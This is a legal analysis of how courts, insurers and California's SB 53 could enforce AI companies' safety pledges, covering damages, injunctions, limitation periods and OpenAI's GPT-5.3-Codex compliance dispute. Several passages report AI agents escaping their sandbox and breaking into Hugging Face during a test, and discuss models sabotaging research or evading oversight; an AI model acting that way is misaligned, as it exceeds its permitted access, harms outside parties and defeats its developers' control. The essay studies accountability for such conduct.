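The most direct measure of lost safety is the expected cost of the disaster that the breach made more likely. US agencies make similar calculations when they decide whether a safety rule is worth its cost, and they value a life at around $13 million. They base this figure on the extra money people accept for taking small risks. If workers want an extra $1,300 a year to face an added 1 in 10,000 chance of dying, 10,000 such workers together receive $13 million for one expected death.

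Suppose a breach adds 2 in 100,000 to the chance of an accident that kills 1,000 people. That adds 0.02 expected deaths, for an expected cost of $260,000 at $13 million per death. Divided among 340 million Americans, that is less than a tenth of a cent each. No individual would sue for that amount, and the postage for a class action would far exceed the $260,000 at stake.

If the same breach adds the same 2 in 100,000 to the chance of a disaster that kills 10 million Americans, the expected number of deaths is 200, and the cost is $2.6 billion, or about $8 per American. The total is a serious bill even for a large AI company, and people have brought class actions over less than $8 each.

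But the 2 in 100,000 is made up. The result changes in proportion to it:

| Added chance of disaster | Cost if 1,000 die | Cost if 10 million die | Second cost per American |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1 million | $13,000 | $130 million | about 38 cents |
| 2 in 100,000 | $260,000 | $2.6 billion | about $8 |
| 1 in 1,000 | $13 million | $130 billion | about $380 |

Reasonable experts could defend any row of this table, as with the bystander's added risk of death, so the amount owed for the larger disaster could vary by a factor of 1,000. In the Claude case, the two methods of calculating the loss gave results that differed by less than a factor of two.

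The shortfall in compute is fairly easy to count, but the resulting loss of safety is almost impossible to estimate, and harder to estimate than the loss from a skipped test. An expert would have to say how much more the researchers would have discovered, whether developers would have used the discoveries, and how much safer that would have made the models. She would also have to consider what OpenAI did with the compute it kept. If it used the chips to build more powerful models sooner, the breach may have added danger as well as removing protection. If it used them to run ChatGPT for students, the breach had benefits that a court might want to subtract.

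### Why negligence law waits for harm

A court could accept the $2.6 billion figure and still award nothing, because negligence law compensates people for harm. A plaintiff normally has to prove that the defendant owed her a duty of care, breached it, and caused her harm by doing so.

For ordinary risks, it makes sense to wait until people are harmed before compensating them, because the money then goes to those who suffered the loss. Suppose a factory exposes 1,000 people to a chemical, and 10 of them will become ill and lose $1 million each. The factory could pay everyone $10,000 now or pay the 10 victims $1 million each later, and it would spend $10 million either way. But paying now would give $10,000 each to 990 people who never become ill and leave each victim $990,000 short.

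The argument fails when the company is judgment-proof, as it probably would be after the disasters that safety pledges are meant to prevent.

In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, Ramakrishnan (2026) defends negligence as the main basis for suing AI developers because it is flexible and takes account of the benefits a risky activity brings to others. Ramakrishnan would extend negligence in two ways. Developers would owe compensation for some economic and emotional injuries when a model behaves much as a human wrongdoer would. If a model did something resembling a crime, a jury could hear the case without further proof that the developer had been careless.

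Both changes would help people whom a model has already hurt, but neither would help a bystander whom a cancelled test has not yet hurt. He also thinks that liability after harm is not enough. He warns that it discourages developers from investigating and disclosing the dangers of their own models, since what they find can be used as evidence against them, and he wants regulation that applies before harm occurs.

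A broken pledge could still matter a great deal in a negligence case after an accident. Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025) argue in *Catastrophic Liability* that voluntary AI standards already have some legal force, because American courts ask what care was reasonable, not just what was common in the industry. They cite a 1932 case in which a court held a tugboat owner liable for not having a working radio receiver, although most tugs had none. A company that promised a test and skipped it would have trouble arguing that nobody could reasonably have expected it to run one.

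### What insurers can't cover

Insurers might charge developers for risk if courts won't. A developer required to insure against disasters would pay a premium every year, and its insurer would want to know whether the promised tests had taken place, because it would have to pay for any disaster it covered.

Insurance works best when many small losses happen independently. If an insurer covers 10,000 houses, each worth $300,000 and with a 1 in 1,000 chance of burning down in a year, it can expect about 10 fires, costing $3 million in total. It charges each owner $300 plus expenses, and the premiums roughly cover the claims. If an AI disaster would cost $300 billion and has the same yearly chance of happening, the matching premium is $300 million a year. The insurer would need 1,000 years of premiums to pay that one claim, and the disaster could come in the second year. Covering several developers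 would not spread the risk much if one disaster could bankrupt the insurer.

Anthropic warned its investors in November 2026 that a catastrophe could exceed what the whole insurance industry can cover. If that is right, any premium would reflect only the losses the insurer expected to pay.

The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 caps American operators' liability for a nuclear accident at the maximum insurance available to the industry, as Kierans and colleagues explain. The cap helps victims get paid quickly up to that amount, but it doesn't limit the damage a meltdown could do. A similar cap for AI would leave the largest losses with the public. That may be tolerable for reactors because a federal agency licenses and inspects them.

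### Charging for the disaster after a smaller accident

In *Closing the AI Accountability Gap*, due to appear in the Oregon Law Review in 2027, law professor Gabriel Weil proposes using strict liability and punitive damages to make developers pay for these uninsurable risks. Under strict liability, a developer would pay for harm even if it had been careful. Courts normally use punitive damages to punish malicious or reckless conduct, but Weil would also use them when an AI system causes a limited harm that could easily have been a catastrophe. He would base the amount on the size of the catastrophic risk the developer took.

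Suppose a breach creates the $2.6 billion expected cost in the earlier example, and also a 1 in 10 chance of a smaller accident, in which an AI agent shuts down a hospital's computers and causes $5 million of damage. Nine times out of ten the developer pays nothing. To make it pay $2.6 billion on average, a court would have to add $26 billion to the hospital's award when the smaller accident happens. A developer expecting that would have a strong reason to keep its pledge.

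The idea has advantages. Any court would recognise the hospital's injury, so standing is not a problem, and the company pays while it still exists. The accident is also evidence that the developer's controls can fail.

The biggest legal objection is constitutional, because the Supreme Court said in *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003) that punitive damages of ten or more times the compensation will rarely be acceptable. The hospital's award would be 5,200 times its compensation. With a limit of nine times, the developer would pay $45 million. If it had a 1 in 10 chance of having to pay, its expected payment would be $4.5 million, less than 0.2 percent of the risk it created.

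Weil's supporters could cite *TXO v. Alliance Resources* (1993), in which the Supreme Court upheld $10 million in punitive damages on $19,000 of actual loss, partly because the defendant's scheme could have done far more damage. But in *Philip Morris v. Williams* (2007), the Court barred juries from punishing a company for harm to people outside the lawsuit, and nearly everyone an AI catastrophe would kill is outside the hospital's lawsuit. A statute could state the new rule more clearly than judges could, but it would have to respect the same constitutional limits.

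The $26 billion figure still depends on the unproven 2 in 100,000, and now also on the 1 in 10. A jury might find the exercise easier if a computer system had been wrecked, but it could not learn from that accident how likely ten million deaths had been.

Some breaches, such as one that helps someone make a pathogen in secret, may never produce a suitable accident. The compute pledge is an even harder case, since a hospital would have to show that its agent failed because OpenAI had not done the research. A developer facing a $26 billion bill for a small accident would also have a strong incentive to settle with the hospital quickly and keep the details secret, which is a more extreme form of the problem Ramakrishnan sees in liability generally.

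## Court orders to stop a deployment: one blocked account and a request to halt the frontier

A judge can order a company to do something without assigning a dollar value to the danger. On 13 April 2026, Judge Harold Kahn of San Francisco Superior Court ordered OpenAI to keep one man's ChatGPT account locked for about three weeks. The four nonprofits want the same court to stop five developers from building more capable models. An order to run a promised test before release would fall between these two in scope.

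### One man's account

The plaintiff, suing as Jane Doe, said that her ex-boyfriend had stalked her for months with ChatGPT's help. *Plaintiff Jane Doe's Ex Parte Application* (2026), filed by her lawyers at Edelson PC, describes dozens of fake psychological reports about her that he generated and sent to her family, friends and clients. He also left threatening voicemails and sent her family an encoded death threat. Police arrested him in January on four felony counts, including bomb threats and assault with a deadly weapon. A criminal court found him incompetent and committed him to a mental health facility, but the state took too long to transfer him from jail, and he went free on 8 April.

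In August 2025 OpenAI's automated system deactivated his account for "Mass Casualty Weapons" activity. The company upheld the ban on appeal, then reversed the decision the next day and apologised to him. When Doe reported him by name in November, OpenAI called her report "extremely serious and troubling", but she saw no further action.

Some of her evidence was weaker than it looked. Her lawyers emphasised a chat titled "Fetal suffocation calculation", but the law professor Eugene Volokh guesses in *Court Orders OpenAI to Cut off (for 3 Weeks) ChatGPT Access* (The Volokh Conspiracy, 2026) that it was about the man's theories of sleep apnea and not a plan for violence.

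Doe sued on 9 April and asked that OpenAI block the user's account, stop him from opening new ones, tell her if he tried to get back in, warn the police and other possible victims, and hand over his chat logs. OpenAI agreed to block the account and rejected the rest, according to The Decoder. The judge ordered it to keep the account locked until a hearing on 6 May and to give Doe's lawyers the logs by 17 April, Bloomberg Government reported. It is unclear whether the judge extended the order in May.

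Doe's lawyers also cited a safety pledge. After a mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, Canada, OpenAI had promised the Canadian government that it would strengthen its system for referring dangerous users to the police. The lawyers used this promise as evidence that the warnings Doe wanted would put little burden on OpenAI, not to argue that it gave her any rights. This may be the easiest way to use a pledge in court, since a developer can hardly call an order ruinous when it has already promised to do the same thing.

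### What a judge weighs

The federal test for a preliminary injunction comes from the U.S. Supreme Court's *Winter v. Natural Resources Defense Council, Inc* (2008). Environmental groups wanted to restrict the Navy's use of sonar in training off southern California, because it might injure whales and dolphins. They argued that the Navy should first have prepared a full environmental impact statement. A plaintiff in their position has to show four things:

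- She will probably win at trial.
- She will probably suffer irreparable harm without the order.
- The balance of hardships favours her.
- The order would be in the public interest.

The lower courts had held that a "possibility" of irreparable harm was enough if the plaintiff had a strong case. The Supreme Court called this too lenient. It removed the two restrictions that the Navy had challenged because it found that effective training against enemy submarines plainly mattered more than the harm to the groups. Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg, dissenting, would have let a very strong case make up for a lower likelihood of harm.

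A plaintiff who has already won at trial faces a similar test for a permanent injunction. In *eBay v. MercExchange* (2006), the Supreme Court required such a plaintiff to show that the injury is irreparable, that money would be inadequate, that the balance of hardships justifies an order, and that the order would not harm the public interest. MercExchange had proved that eBay infringed its patent, but the Court refused to make an injunction automatic. So someone who proves that a developer broke a binding pledge might still not get a court order enforcing it.

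When considering a preliminary order, California judges weigh the plaintiff's chance of winning and the harm each side could suffer before the case is decided. A stronger showing on one factor can make up for a weaker showing on the other, as Edelson PC argued on Doe's behalf. The plaintiff must still have some chance of winning, however severe the harm would be.

### Suing because of a fear

Courts have long heard suits to prevent a harm that has not happened, known as *quia timet* ("because he fears") suits. In the English case *Fletcher v. Bealey* (1884), a paper maker feared that a neighbour's heap of chemical waste would eventually leak into the river he used. The judge required proof that the danger was imminent, that the damage would be practically irreparable, and that the paper maker could not protect himself later. The paper maker lost because nothing had leaked yet, careful management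 might keep the waste out of the river, and somebody might meanwhile discover how to make it harmless.

A defendant could make all of these arguments about an AI model it has not finished training. They are less convincing a week before release, especially if the defendant plans to let people download the model, because it could never get the copies back.

American courts have sometimes been more generous. In *Pennsylvania v. West Virginia* (1923), the Supreme Court blocked a law that would have kept natural gas inside West Virginia, though no official had yet enforced it. The Court said that a plaintiff need not wait for an injury to happen, because if it is "certainly impending, that is enough". Ninety years later, in *Clapper*, the Court required plaintiffs to prove that a threatened injury was "certainly impending".

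Perhaps the most useful precedent for a pledge case is *Village of Wilsonville v. SCA Services* (1981). A company with a state permit was burying toxic waste partly above an abandoned coal mine. The Illinois Supreme Court ordered it to close the site and dig up the waste, because the ground would probably sink and release chemicals. The majority required a high probability of injury. Justice Howard Ryan agreed with the result but thought a lower probability should be enough when the harm would be severe. A bystander could get an order against a fairly unlikely catastrophe under Ryan's standard, but under the majority's she would need evidence about the particular model as good as the village's evidence about the mine.

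### A three-week test and an indefinite freeze

A plaintiff can easily show that money would be inadequate, because death is irreparable and no developer could pay for a disaster costing $300 billion. In federal court, the difficulty is showing that the disaster is likely, because the hypothetical developer that skipped its biological weapons test raised the chance of one by only 1 in 1,000.

A plaintiff who wants only the test could instead describe the harm as the company making an irreversible decision without knowing the danger. The U.S. Supreme Court gave this argument a little support in a case about Navy sonar, when it noted that environmental impact statements exist partly to supply missing information. It also considered that the Navy had used sonar in the same waters for 40 years, so this was not a new activity "with completely unknown effects". Deploying a new AI model is much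 closer to being one. But a statute required the Navy to study the effects of its actions, and a plaintiff with only a pledge would have to persuade the judge that the pledge entitled her to the information.

The people with the best claims to standing have some of the weakest claims to an injunction, because money can compensate them. A subscriber who overpaid by $20 can get her $20 back, and an investor can recover her loss too. A nonprofit suing under the Unfair Competition Law has a stronger claim to an injunction on this point, because that law gives it no damages for its staff time.

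Judge Richard Posner turned the weighing into a formula in *American Hospital Supply v. Hospital Products* (1986). A judge should grant a preliminary injunction if

P × H(plaintiff) > (1 − P) × H(defendant)

where P is the chance that the plaintiff wins at trial, H(plaintiff) is the irreparable harm to her if the judge wrongly refuses the order, and H(defendant) is the irreparable harm to the other side if the judge wrongly grants it.

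For the skipped test, the expected harm was $300 million and launching early was worth $100 million to the company. If the plaintiff has a 60 percent chance of winning, the two sides of the formula are $180 million (0.6 × $300 million) and $40 million (0.4 × $100 million), so the judge should order the test. But the $300 million is the harm to everybody, and one American's share of it is less than a dollar, so the plaintiff needs the judge to give the public interest a lot of weight.

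The freeze gives much less stable results. In one example, the nonprofits have a 5 percent chance of winning. Stopping until trial would cost the developers $200 billion and cut the chance of a $10 trillion disaster by one percentage point, an expected saving of $100 billion. The nonprofits' side comes to 0.05 × $100 billion, or $5 billion, and the developers' side to 0.95 × $200 billion, or $190 billion, so the nonprofits lose badly. But if the disaster would kill every American, the loss at $13 million per life is about $4.4 quadrillion. The nonprofits' side rises to $2.2 trillion, and they win easily.

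All these inputs are invented, and a judge would be right to distrust a method that can justify halting an industry when the plaintiff has a 5 percent chance of winning. *Winter* rules out this method in federal court because a plaintiff must show that irreparable harm is likely, no matter how large the harm would be. California's sliding scale leaves more room for the argument.

### What stopping would cost

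A freeze would also delay the benefits of the next models, in medicine for instance, and the developers would surely argue that it would harm national defence. In *Winter*, the Supreme Court deferred heavily to naval officers' predictions about how the restrictions would affect training, though it said that military interests don't always prevail. If generals told a judge that the armed forces needed a stronger model, the nonprofits would have trouble answering. The developers would find it harder to argue that a three-week test threatened the country.

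Judges who take a danger seriously may still refuse to stop the activity immediately. In the 1970s, Reserve Mining was dumping 67,000 tons of waste containing asbestos-like fibres into Lake Superior every day. A trial judge shut the plant down in April 1974, but an appeals court suspended the shutdown two days later, partly because more than 3,000 people worked there. In 1975, the appeals court agreed that the fibres were a reasonable medical concern but gave the company time to move its dumping to land. An AI developer would probably ask for similar time to fix a problem, but a delay would protect the public less if the danger grew with each new model.

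The plaintiff may also have to post a bond to compensate the defendant if the order turns out to be wrong. Doe's lawyers asked the judge to waive hers because locking one account cost OpenAI nothing. On the invented figures, the bond would be $100 million for the delayed launch and $200 billion for the freeze. If a bonding company charged 1 percent a year, the plaintiff would pay $1 million a year for the first bond or $2 billion a year for the second. Even the smaller fee could keep a nonprofit out of court. Federal judges sometimes accept a token bond in public-interest cases but may hesitate when the defendant could lose billions.

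### Supervising the order

A federal injunction must describe in reasonable detail what the defendant has to do. "Run the biological weapons test in your framework before releasing this model" nearly meets this standard, though the company might run a weak version of the test. "Do not develop a more capable model" would cause repeated disputes, because a judge would have to decide whether a given experiment made a model more capable or only cheaper to run, and she would depend on the defendant's own engineers to tell her. She could appoint an expert to monitor compliance. Three technical experts helped enforce the settlement in the US government's antitrust case against Microsoft, but they were checking the disclosure of software interfaces, which are much better understood than the capabilities of an unfinished model.

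An order to test before release doesn't cover a model that a company uses only internally, though such a model can still do damage outside the company. The agents that broke into Hugging Face were taking a test at the time. A plaintiff would need a pledge that applies to internal use, such as OpenAI's promise to halt development at its Critical threshold. She would also need a way to find out what the company was doing, since no customer would ever see the model.

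An injunction normally binds the defendant, its staff and others who knowingly help it break the order, but not its rivals. If a judge stops one developer for a year, competitors with worse safeguards may take its customers, and the public could end up less safe. This is a serious objection to stopping one company, a weaker one to stopping five, and hardly an objection to requiring a three-week test.

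A federal order must also fit the plaintiff's injury. In *Trump v. CASA* (2025), the Supreme Court held that federal judges probably cannot issue orders broader than necessary to give the plaintiffs complete relief. It accepted that such relief can incidentally help others, as when an order to turn down loud music for one neighbor also helps the rest of the street. An order to test a model before anyone can use it seems to fit that exception, because a developer cannot test the model for one plaintiff alone.

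### Free speech and political questions

OpenAI told the judge in Doe's case that cutting off the ex-boyfriend might violate his freedom of speech. It cited *Packingham v. North Carolina* (2017), in which the Supreme Court struck down a law banning registered sex offenders from social media. Volokh thinks the concern is serious because OpenAI may drop a user when it likes, but a court order is government action, and because the ex-boyfriend was not there to argue for himself. According to The Volokh Conspiracy, the judge apparently did not discuss the user's rights.

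A test before release would take nothing away from a user who already has access. A freeze would stop companies from offering new systems, and they would probably argue that code and chatbot answers are speech. The law on this is unsettled. In May 2025, at an early stage of a suit over a teenager's suicide, a federal judge in Florida declined to treat the output of Character.AI's chatbots as speech. In a case about a shooting at Florida State University, a victim's widow is also arguing that the First Amendment doesn't protect OpenAI, according to Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*.

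A company's own promise weakens its free-speech defence. In *Cohen v. Cowles Media* (1991), two newspapers promised a source anonymity and then printed his name. The Supreme Court held that the First Amendment did not stop him from suing over the broken promise, since the newspapers had imposed the restriction on themselves. A developer that promised to hold back an untested model likewise restricted itself. But the source in *Cohen* sought damages, and judges are much more reluctant to forbid speech in advance than to award damages afterwards.

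Federal courts also refuse to decide "political questions", meaning those that belong to Congress or the president or that no legal standard can answer. After National Guard troops killed four students at Kent State University in 1970, other students asked the courts to supervise the Guard's training, but the Supreme Court refused in *Gilligan v. Morgan* (1973). In 2009 a federal judge in California dismissed an Alaskan village's climate suit against energy companies, partly because she saw no legal standard for deciding how much warming was reasonable.

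The freeze the nonprofits requested is open to this objection because a judge would have to decide what level of capability is too high without a statute to guide her. State courts are not bound by the federal doctrine, but they also avoid doing the legislature's job. A suit to enforce a promised test mostly avoids the problem because the company chose the standard. A vague pledge raises it again, since a judge asked whether safeguards "sufficiently minimize" a risk would have to decide how much risk is acceptable.

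### Orders that stop nothing

A judge who won't block a release can still order a narrower remedy. In *Winter*, the Supreme Court observed that the environmental groups were ultimately entitled, at most, to an impact statement, not an end to sonar training. It suggested an order tailored to preparing the statement, or a declaration of what the law required. By analogy, a court could make the developer run its test but let it sell the model in the meantime. A plaintiff has good reason to resist this if the company promised to test *before* release, since most of the promise's value lay in the timing. A company that merely wants to beat a rival to market also can't point to a serious threat to national security, as the Navy could.

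A disclosure order would require the company to say whether it ran the test and what it found. Complying would cost almost nothing, and customers, investors and regulators could all use the answer. The results might also help an attacker, so the judge could restrict them to lawyers and experts. An audit goes further, because an outside specialist would check whether the test was any good. The audit might take a few weeks and would need the company's cooperation.

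An order requiring notice before release may be the most valuable of the small orders. If the developer had to tell the plaintiff 30 days before launching a model, she could return to court while the judge could still prevent the breach. Without notice, she would probably learn about a cancelled test from a journalist months later. Notice wouldn't make anyone safer if she had no case when it arrived, and a company whose rival was about to launch would object to the delay.

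OpenAI is already under a narrow preventive order in a trademark dispute. IYO, a maker of wearable devices, objected to OpenAI's plan to use the name "io" for hardware. OpenAI said it would not use the name, but Judge Trina Thompson questioned its sincerity because it had also tried to postpone the hearing until about a month before it might launch a device (Bloomberg Law, *OpenAI’s ‘io’ Move Is ‘Red Flag’ in Trademark Suit, Judge Says*, 2026). She barred it from using the name while the case continues (Bloomberg Law, *OpenAI Barred From Using ‘io’ Name for Devices in Trademark Suit*, 2026).

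Thompson acted months before any product was due and did not rely on OpenAI's assurance about its future conduct. The San Francisco judge did the same when he ordered OpenAI to keep an already suspended account locked. A developer caught skipping a test will probably promise to run the next one, and these rulings suggest that a judge need not rely on that promise. But IYO had the advantage of a federal law that presumes irreparable harm in trademark cases once the plaintiff shows that she will probably win. No such presumption exists for safety pledges.

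### Too early, then too late

Doe went to court the day after her ex-boyfriend's release. Someone suing over a broken pledge will find it harder to know when to sue, and Elon Musk's case against OpenAI shows the risk of waiting. Musk donated $38 million to OpenAI when it was a nonprofit. He sued in 2024, accusing its leaders of betraying its charitable mission by turning it into a business.

Musk first asked for a preliminary injunction to stop the conversion. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers of the federal court in Oakland rarely grants them. When she heard his request in February 2025, she had last granted one in 2020, according to Fortune (2025). She denied the request in March because Musk had not shown that he would probably win, but she offered him an early trial.

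The trial took three weeks in the spring of 2026. The jury deliberated for about two hours and found that Musk had sued too late. OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026) reports that the verdict was only advisory, but the judge adopted it and dismissed his claims. She said that "a substantial amount of evidence" supported the finding, according to Michigan Public (2026), but neither she nor the jury decided whether OpenAI had betrayed its mission.

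The Free Press Journal (2026) reports that Musk had three years to sue for breach of a charitable trust and two for unjust enrichment, and that he will appeal. Ars Technica's *Elon Musk took too long to sue OpenAI, jury unanimously agrees* (2026) reports that the jury found he knew of the restructuring plans as early as 2021. OpenAI did not complete its restructuring until October 2025. If Musk had sued in 2021, OpenAI could have replied that its plans might change and that he had lost nothing yet.

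The judge refused the injunction for reasons other than the plaintiff suing too early, so the case isn't a perfect example of someone being too early to sue and then too late. But it does show that the deadline for suing can pass while the outcome is still uncertain. This should particularly worry AI safety groups, because they watch companies closely and will struggle to say that they didn't know what a company was doing.

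When the time starts depends on the claim. California's main rules are roughly these:

| Claim | Time limit | When it usually starts |
|---|---|---|
| Breach of a written contract | 4 years | At the breach, even if nobody has suffered harm |
| Breach of a spoken promise | 2 years | At the breach |
| Unfair Competition Law | 4 years | When the plaintiff first has a complete claim, including her loss |
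| Fraud | 3 years | When the plaintiff discovers the deception or should have |
| Physical injury or death through negligence | 2 years | At the injury or death, or later if the plaintiff had no reason to suspect wrongdoing |

If the hypothetical developer releases its untested model in February 2027, a customer whose written contract includes the pledge has until February 2031 to sue for breach. She may have until July 2031 if the company hid the cancelled test and she could not have learned of it before the journalist's report in July 2027. If terrorists use the model in 2032, the contract claim will have expired by then, but bereaved families can still sue for negligence until about 2034 and use the broken pledge as evidence of carelessness.

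Even a bystander who could enforce the pledge might never be able to do so in federal court. The four-year period for suing would start at the breach, but she would not have standing until the danger was imminent, and by then the period could easily have expired.

If a pledge's schedule is vague, so is the deadline to sue over it. If OpenAI owed its safety researchers 5 percent of its compute each year from July 2023, the time to sue over the first year's shortfall probably ends in July 2028. If it could leave most of the compute until the fourth year, the time to sue over that part doesn't start until July 2027. If a developer announces in advance that it won't keep a binding promise, the other side can sue at once or wait until performance is due. If they wait, the time to sue normally starts on the due date.

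## The GPT-5.3-Codex complaint under California's SB 53

A legislature can remove the problem of suing too early or too late by making the broken promise itself a violation. California did this in SB 53, which took effect on 1 January 2026. Five weeks later, OpenAI released a coding model called GPT-5.3-Codex. Nolan (2026) reports in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* that the Midas Project, which monitors AI companies, accused OpenAI of leaving out safeguards that its own framework required. The accusation did not depend on the model having hurt anyone. OpenAI said it had complied.

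### The disputed safeguard

GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model that OpenAI treated as "High" in cybersecurity. The *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) explains that the company was not certain the model had reached this threshold but could not rule it out, because the model had met the mark on all of OpenAI's three hacking tests. OpenAI added safeguards against outsiders misusing the model. The dispute is instead about misalignment, in which a model acts against its developer's intentions, for example by sabotaging research or escaping its controls.

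OpenAI's Preparedness Framework requires "safeguards meeting High standard against misalignment" before "large-scale internal deployment" of a model rated High in cybersecurity. OpenAI replied that it needs these safeguards only when the hacking ability occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, roughly the ability to carry out a long operation without human direction. It said GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown this autonomy. It also called the framework's wording "ambiguous" and promised to clarify it in a later version.

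The framework's text gives OpenAI some support. The words "in conjunction with" appear in a column describing the risks that the safeguards are meant to reduce. The column listing the safeguards is headed "guidelines", although the relevant entry begins with "Require".

The Midas Project's reading still seems better, because there is nothing about autonomy in the requirement itself. The framework also has a separate entry for long-range autonomy, which calls for a misalignment report if a model is rated High in any category. If the cybersecurity safeguards also depended on autonomy, they would add little to that entry. AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, written before the dispute, gave much the same reading but qualified it with "probably".

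Even on OpenAI's reading, it is hard to know whether the company complied. OpenAI admitted that it had no robust test of long-range autonomy and relied on substitutes and expert judgment. Its evidence is mixed. The model completed 12 of 15 simulated attacks on computer networks, and a US government tester saw it find new results after tens of hours of work. But it solved none of the multi-stage challenges in a test by Irregular, an outside security company.

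If the safeguards were required, OpenAI would probably lose. It was monitoring the model's internal use only after the fact, and it conceded that this would not be adequate for the safeguards report its framework describes.

The autonomy defence became harder to reuse in July, when OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, argued that the attack clearly showed long-range autonomy and asked where the safeguards were (Nolan 2026, *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models*). The attack involved newer models, so it doesn't show what GPT-5.3-Codex could do in February.

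The attorney general's office told Nolan that it was committed to enforcing the state's AI laws but would not confirm or deny an investigation. It appears to have announced no action over GPT-5.3-Codex since then. It has investigated the Hugging Face attack, and it served OpenAI with a subpoena in September (California Department of Justice, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). In November it sued OpenAI over cybersecurity incidents (*It's the Golden State, not the Wild West*, 2026).

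### A violation without a victim

Under section 22757.15 of California's Business and Professions Code, a large developer owes a civil penalty if it "fails to comply with its own frontier AI framework". The attorney general has to prove that the law covers the company, that its framework required a step, and that the company did not take it. He doesn't have to show that a customer overpaid or estimate how likely a disaster was. Article III does not apply because the state can bring the case in its own courts.

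Under the law, a large frontier developer is a company that has trained a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations and had more than $500 million in revenue the year before. The framework must cover "catastrophic risk", meaning a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage.

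Legislators specified the subjects a framework must cover but left the standards to the company. One subject is the danger that a model used internally will get around its developer's oversight, the issue in the GPT-5.3-Codex dispute. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's September 2025 analysis, *SB 53 (Wiener)*, notes that the bill "simply requires developers to explain" whether and how they handle these risks.

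SB 53 also helps outsiders find violations. When a large developer releases a new model, it must publish summaries of its risk assessments and the other steps it took to follow its framework. A system card can serve this purpose, and OpenAI's card for GPT-5.3-Codex contains most of what outsiders know about the dispute. For a model it only uses internally, the developer publishes no such report and instead sends a confidential summary of the risks to the state's Office of Emergency Services, so a watchdog would have little to check.

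The duty to report incidents is much narrower than the duty to follow a framework. A developer must report a critical safety incident to the state within 15 days, but most kinds of incident count only if they cause death, injury or catastrophic harm. KQED reported in *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* that the attack on Hugging Face did not qualify, and that the law also excludes the type of test OpenAI was running.

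An earlier draft of the bill would probably have come closer to covering it. In July 2025 the definition of an incident included a loss of control that damaged "rights in money or property", according to the committee's earlier analysis, also titled *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025). By September the definition covered a loss of control only if it caused death or bodily injury.

In August 2026 OpenAI asked California to extend SB 53 to models still in training or testing. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* reports that the legislative session was nearly over and that it was unclear whether the change could pass in time.

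### A maximum of $1 million

Latham & Watkins's *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI* (2025) calls SB 53's penalties of up to $1 million per violation "steep", but they look small beside the revenue of the companies that owe them:

| Developer's yearly revenue | $1 million as a share of it | Time needed to earn $1 million |
|---|---|---|
| $500 million | 0.2 percent | about 17.5 hours |
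| $5 billion | 0.02 percent | about 1 hour 45 minutes |
| $20 billion | 0.005 percent | about 26 minutes |

The hypothetical developer that cancelled its biological weapons test earned an extra $100 million by launching early. Even if it were certain to pay the $1 million maximum for one violation, it would still be $99 million ahead. The penalty would remove its profit only if a court counted at least 100 violations. The penalty section doesn't say how to count them, so one skipped test could be a single violation or a new one each day. A judge might hesitate to multiply the penalty without guidance from the legislature.

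The size of the penalty also depends on the violation's "severity". A company that skipped a test without hurting anyone will surely argue that its violation was minor. The attorney general can win without proving an injury, but the company may pay less if there wasn't one.

Under SB 53's good-faith exception, a company is not liable for a false or misleading statement that it made in good faith and that was reasonable in the circumstances. OpenAI told Nolan that it was "confident in our compliance" with SB 53. If OpenAI had not in fact complied, the exception might protect it from a penalty for that statement, because it has an arguable reading of its framework. But the exception covers only statements, so it would not excuse a failure to follow the framework.

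OpenAI would then have to argue about what the framework meant. Courts often read an ambiguous contract against the side that wrote it, which would favour the attorney general. But they can also be reluctant to punish a company for breaking an unclear rule, and it is uncertain which principle they would apply to a rule the company wrote for itself. Letting a developer benefit from its own bad drafting seems wrong, especially when it could have fixed the wording before the release.

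SB 53's enforcement section doesn't mention injunctions, though the California Legislature could have included them, as it has elsewhere. *Civil Code section 1749.8.4*, which enforces rules for online marketplaces, lets the attorney general obtain a $10,000 penalty and "preventive relief", including a temporary or permanent injunction. A judge could take the difference as a sign that legislators did not want courts to stop a release under SB 53.

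The attorney general can probably ask for an injunction anyway by suing under the Unfair Competition Law (UCL), with the breach of SB 53 as the unlawful practice. He could ask a judge to order OpenAI to put the promised safeguards in place before using the model further, but he would have to know about the breach in time.

### From SB 1047 to SB 53

California came close to enacting a much stronger law, SB 1047, in 2024. According to the Legislature's summary, it would have required developers to have the ability to shut a model down completely before they started training it. It would also have required independent audits and prohibited the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophic harm. The bill itself would have allowed the attorney general to seek an injunction.

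SB 1047's largest penalties went up to 10 percent of what the computing power used to train the model would have cost, and up to 30 percent after a first violation. If the computing power cost $300 million, a developer could have owed $30 million the first time and $90 million the next. But these penalties applied only if the violation had caused harm or posed an imminent threat to public safety, so a skipped test that seemed harmless would probably not have qualified. SB 53's maximum penalty is far lower, but the law is better suited to a pledge broken before any harm occurs.

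OpenAI and other large technology companies opposed SB 1047. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, objecting that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security". He also wrote that the state could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting. An expert group he set up then recommended an approach based largely on transparency. Senator Scott Wiener, who had written SB 1047, drafted SB 53 to put that approach into effect.

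When the Assembly's privacy committee considered SB 53 on 16 July 2025, only the attorney general could enforce it, and the bill left the penalty unspecified. The committee proposed filling in the enforcement provisions. By the committee's next analysis, on 11 September, legislators had added a maximum penalty of $10 million and then cut it to $1 million. The committee said the cut was one of several changes meant "to address opposition concerns".

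The other changes also affect whether anyone can prove that a developer broke its framework:

| | July 2025, with the committee's amendments | September 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue of the developers with the main duties | $100 million or more | More than $500 million |
| Independent audits of compliance | Every year from 2030 | None |
| Risk assessments of internal use | Public | Confidential summaries to the state |
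| False statements | No good-faith exception | Good-faith exception |
| Deaths or serious injuries in a catastrophic risk | More than 100 | More than 50 |

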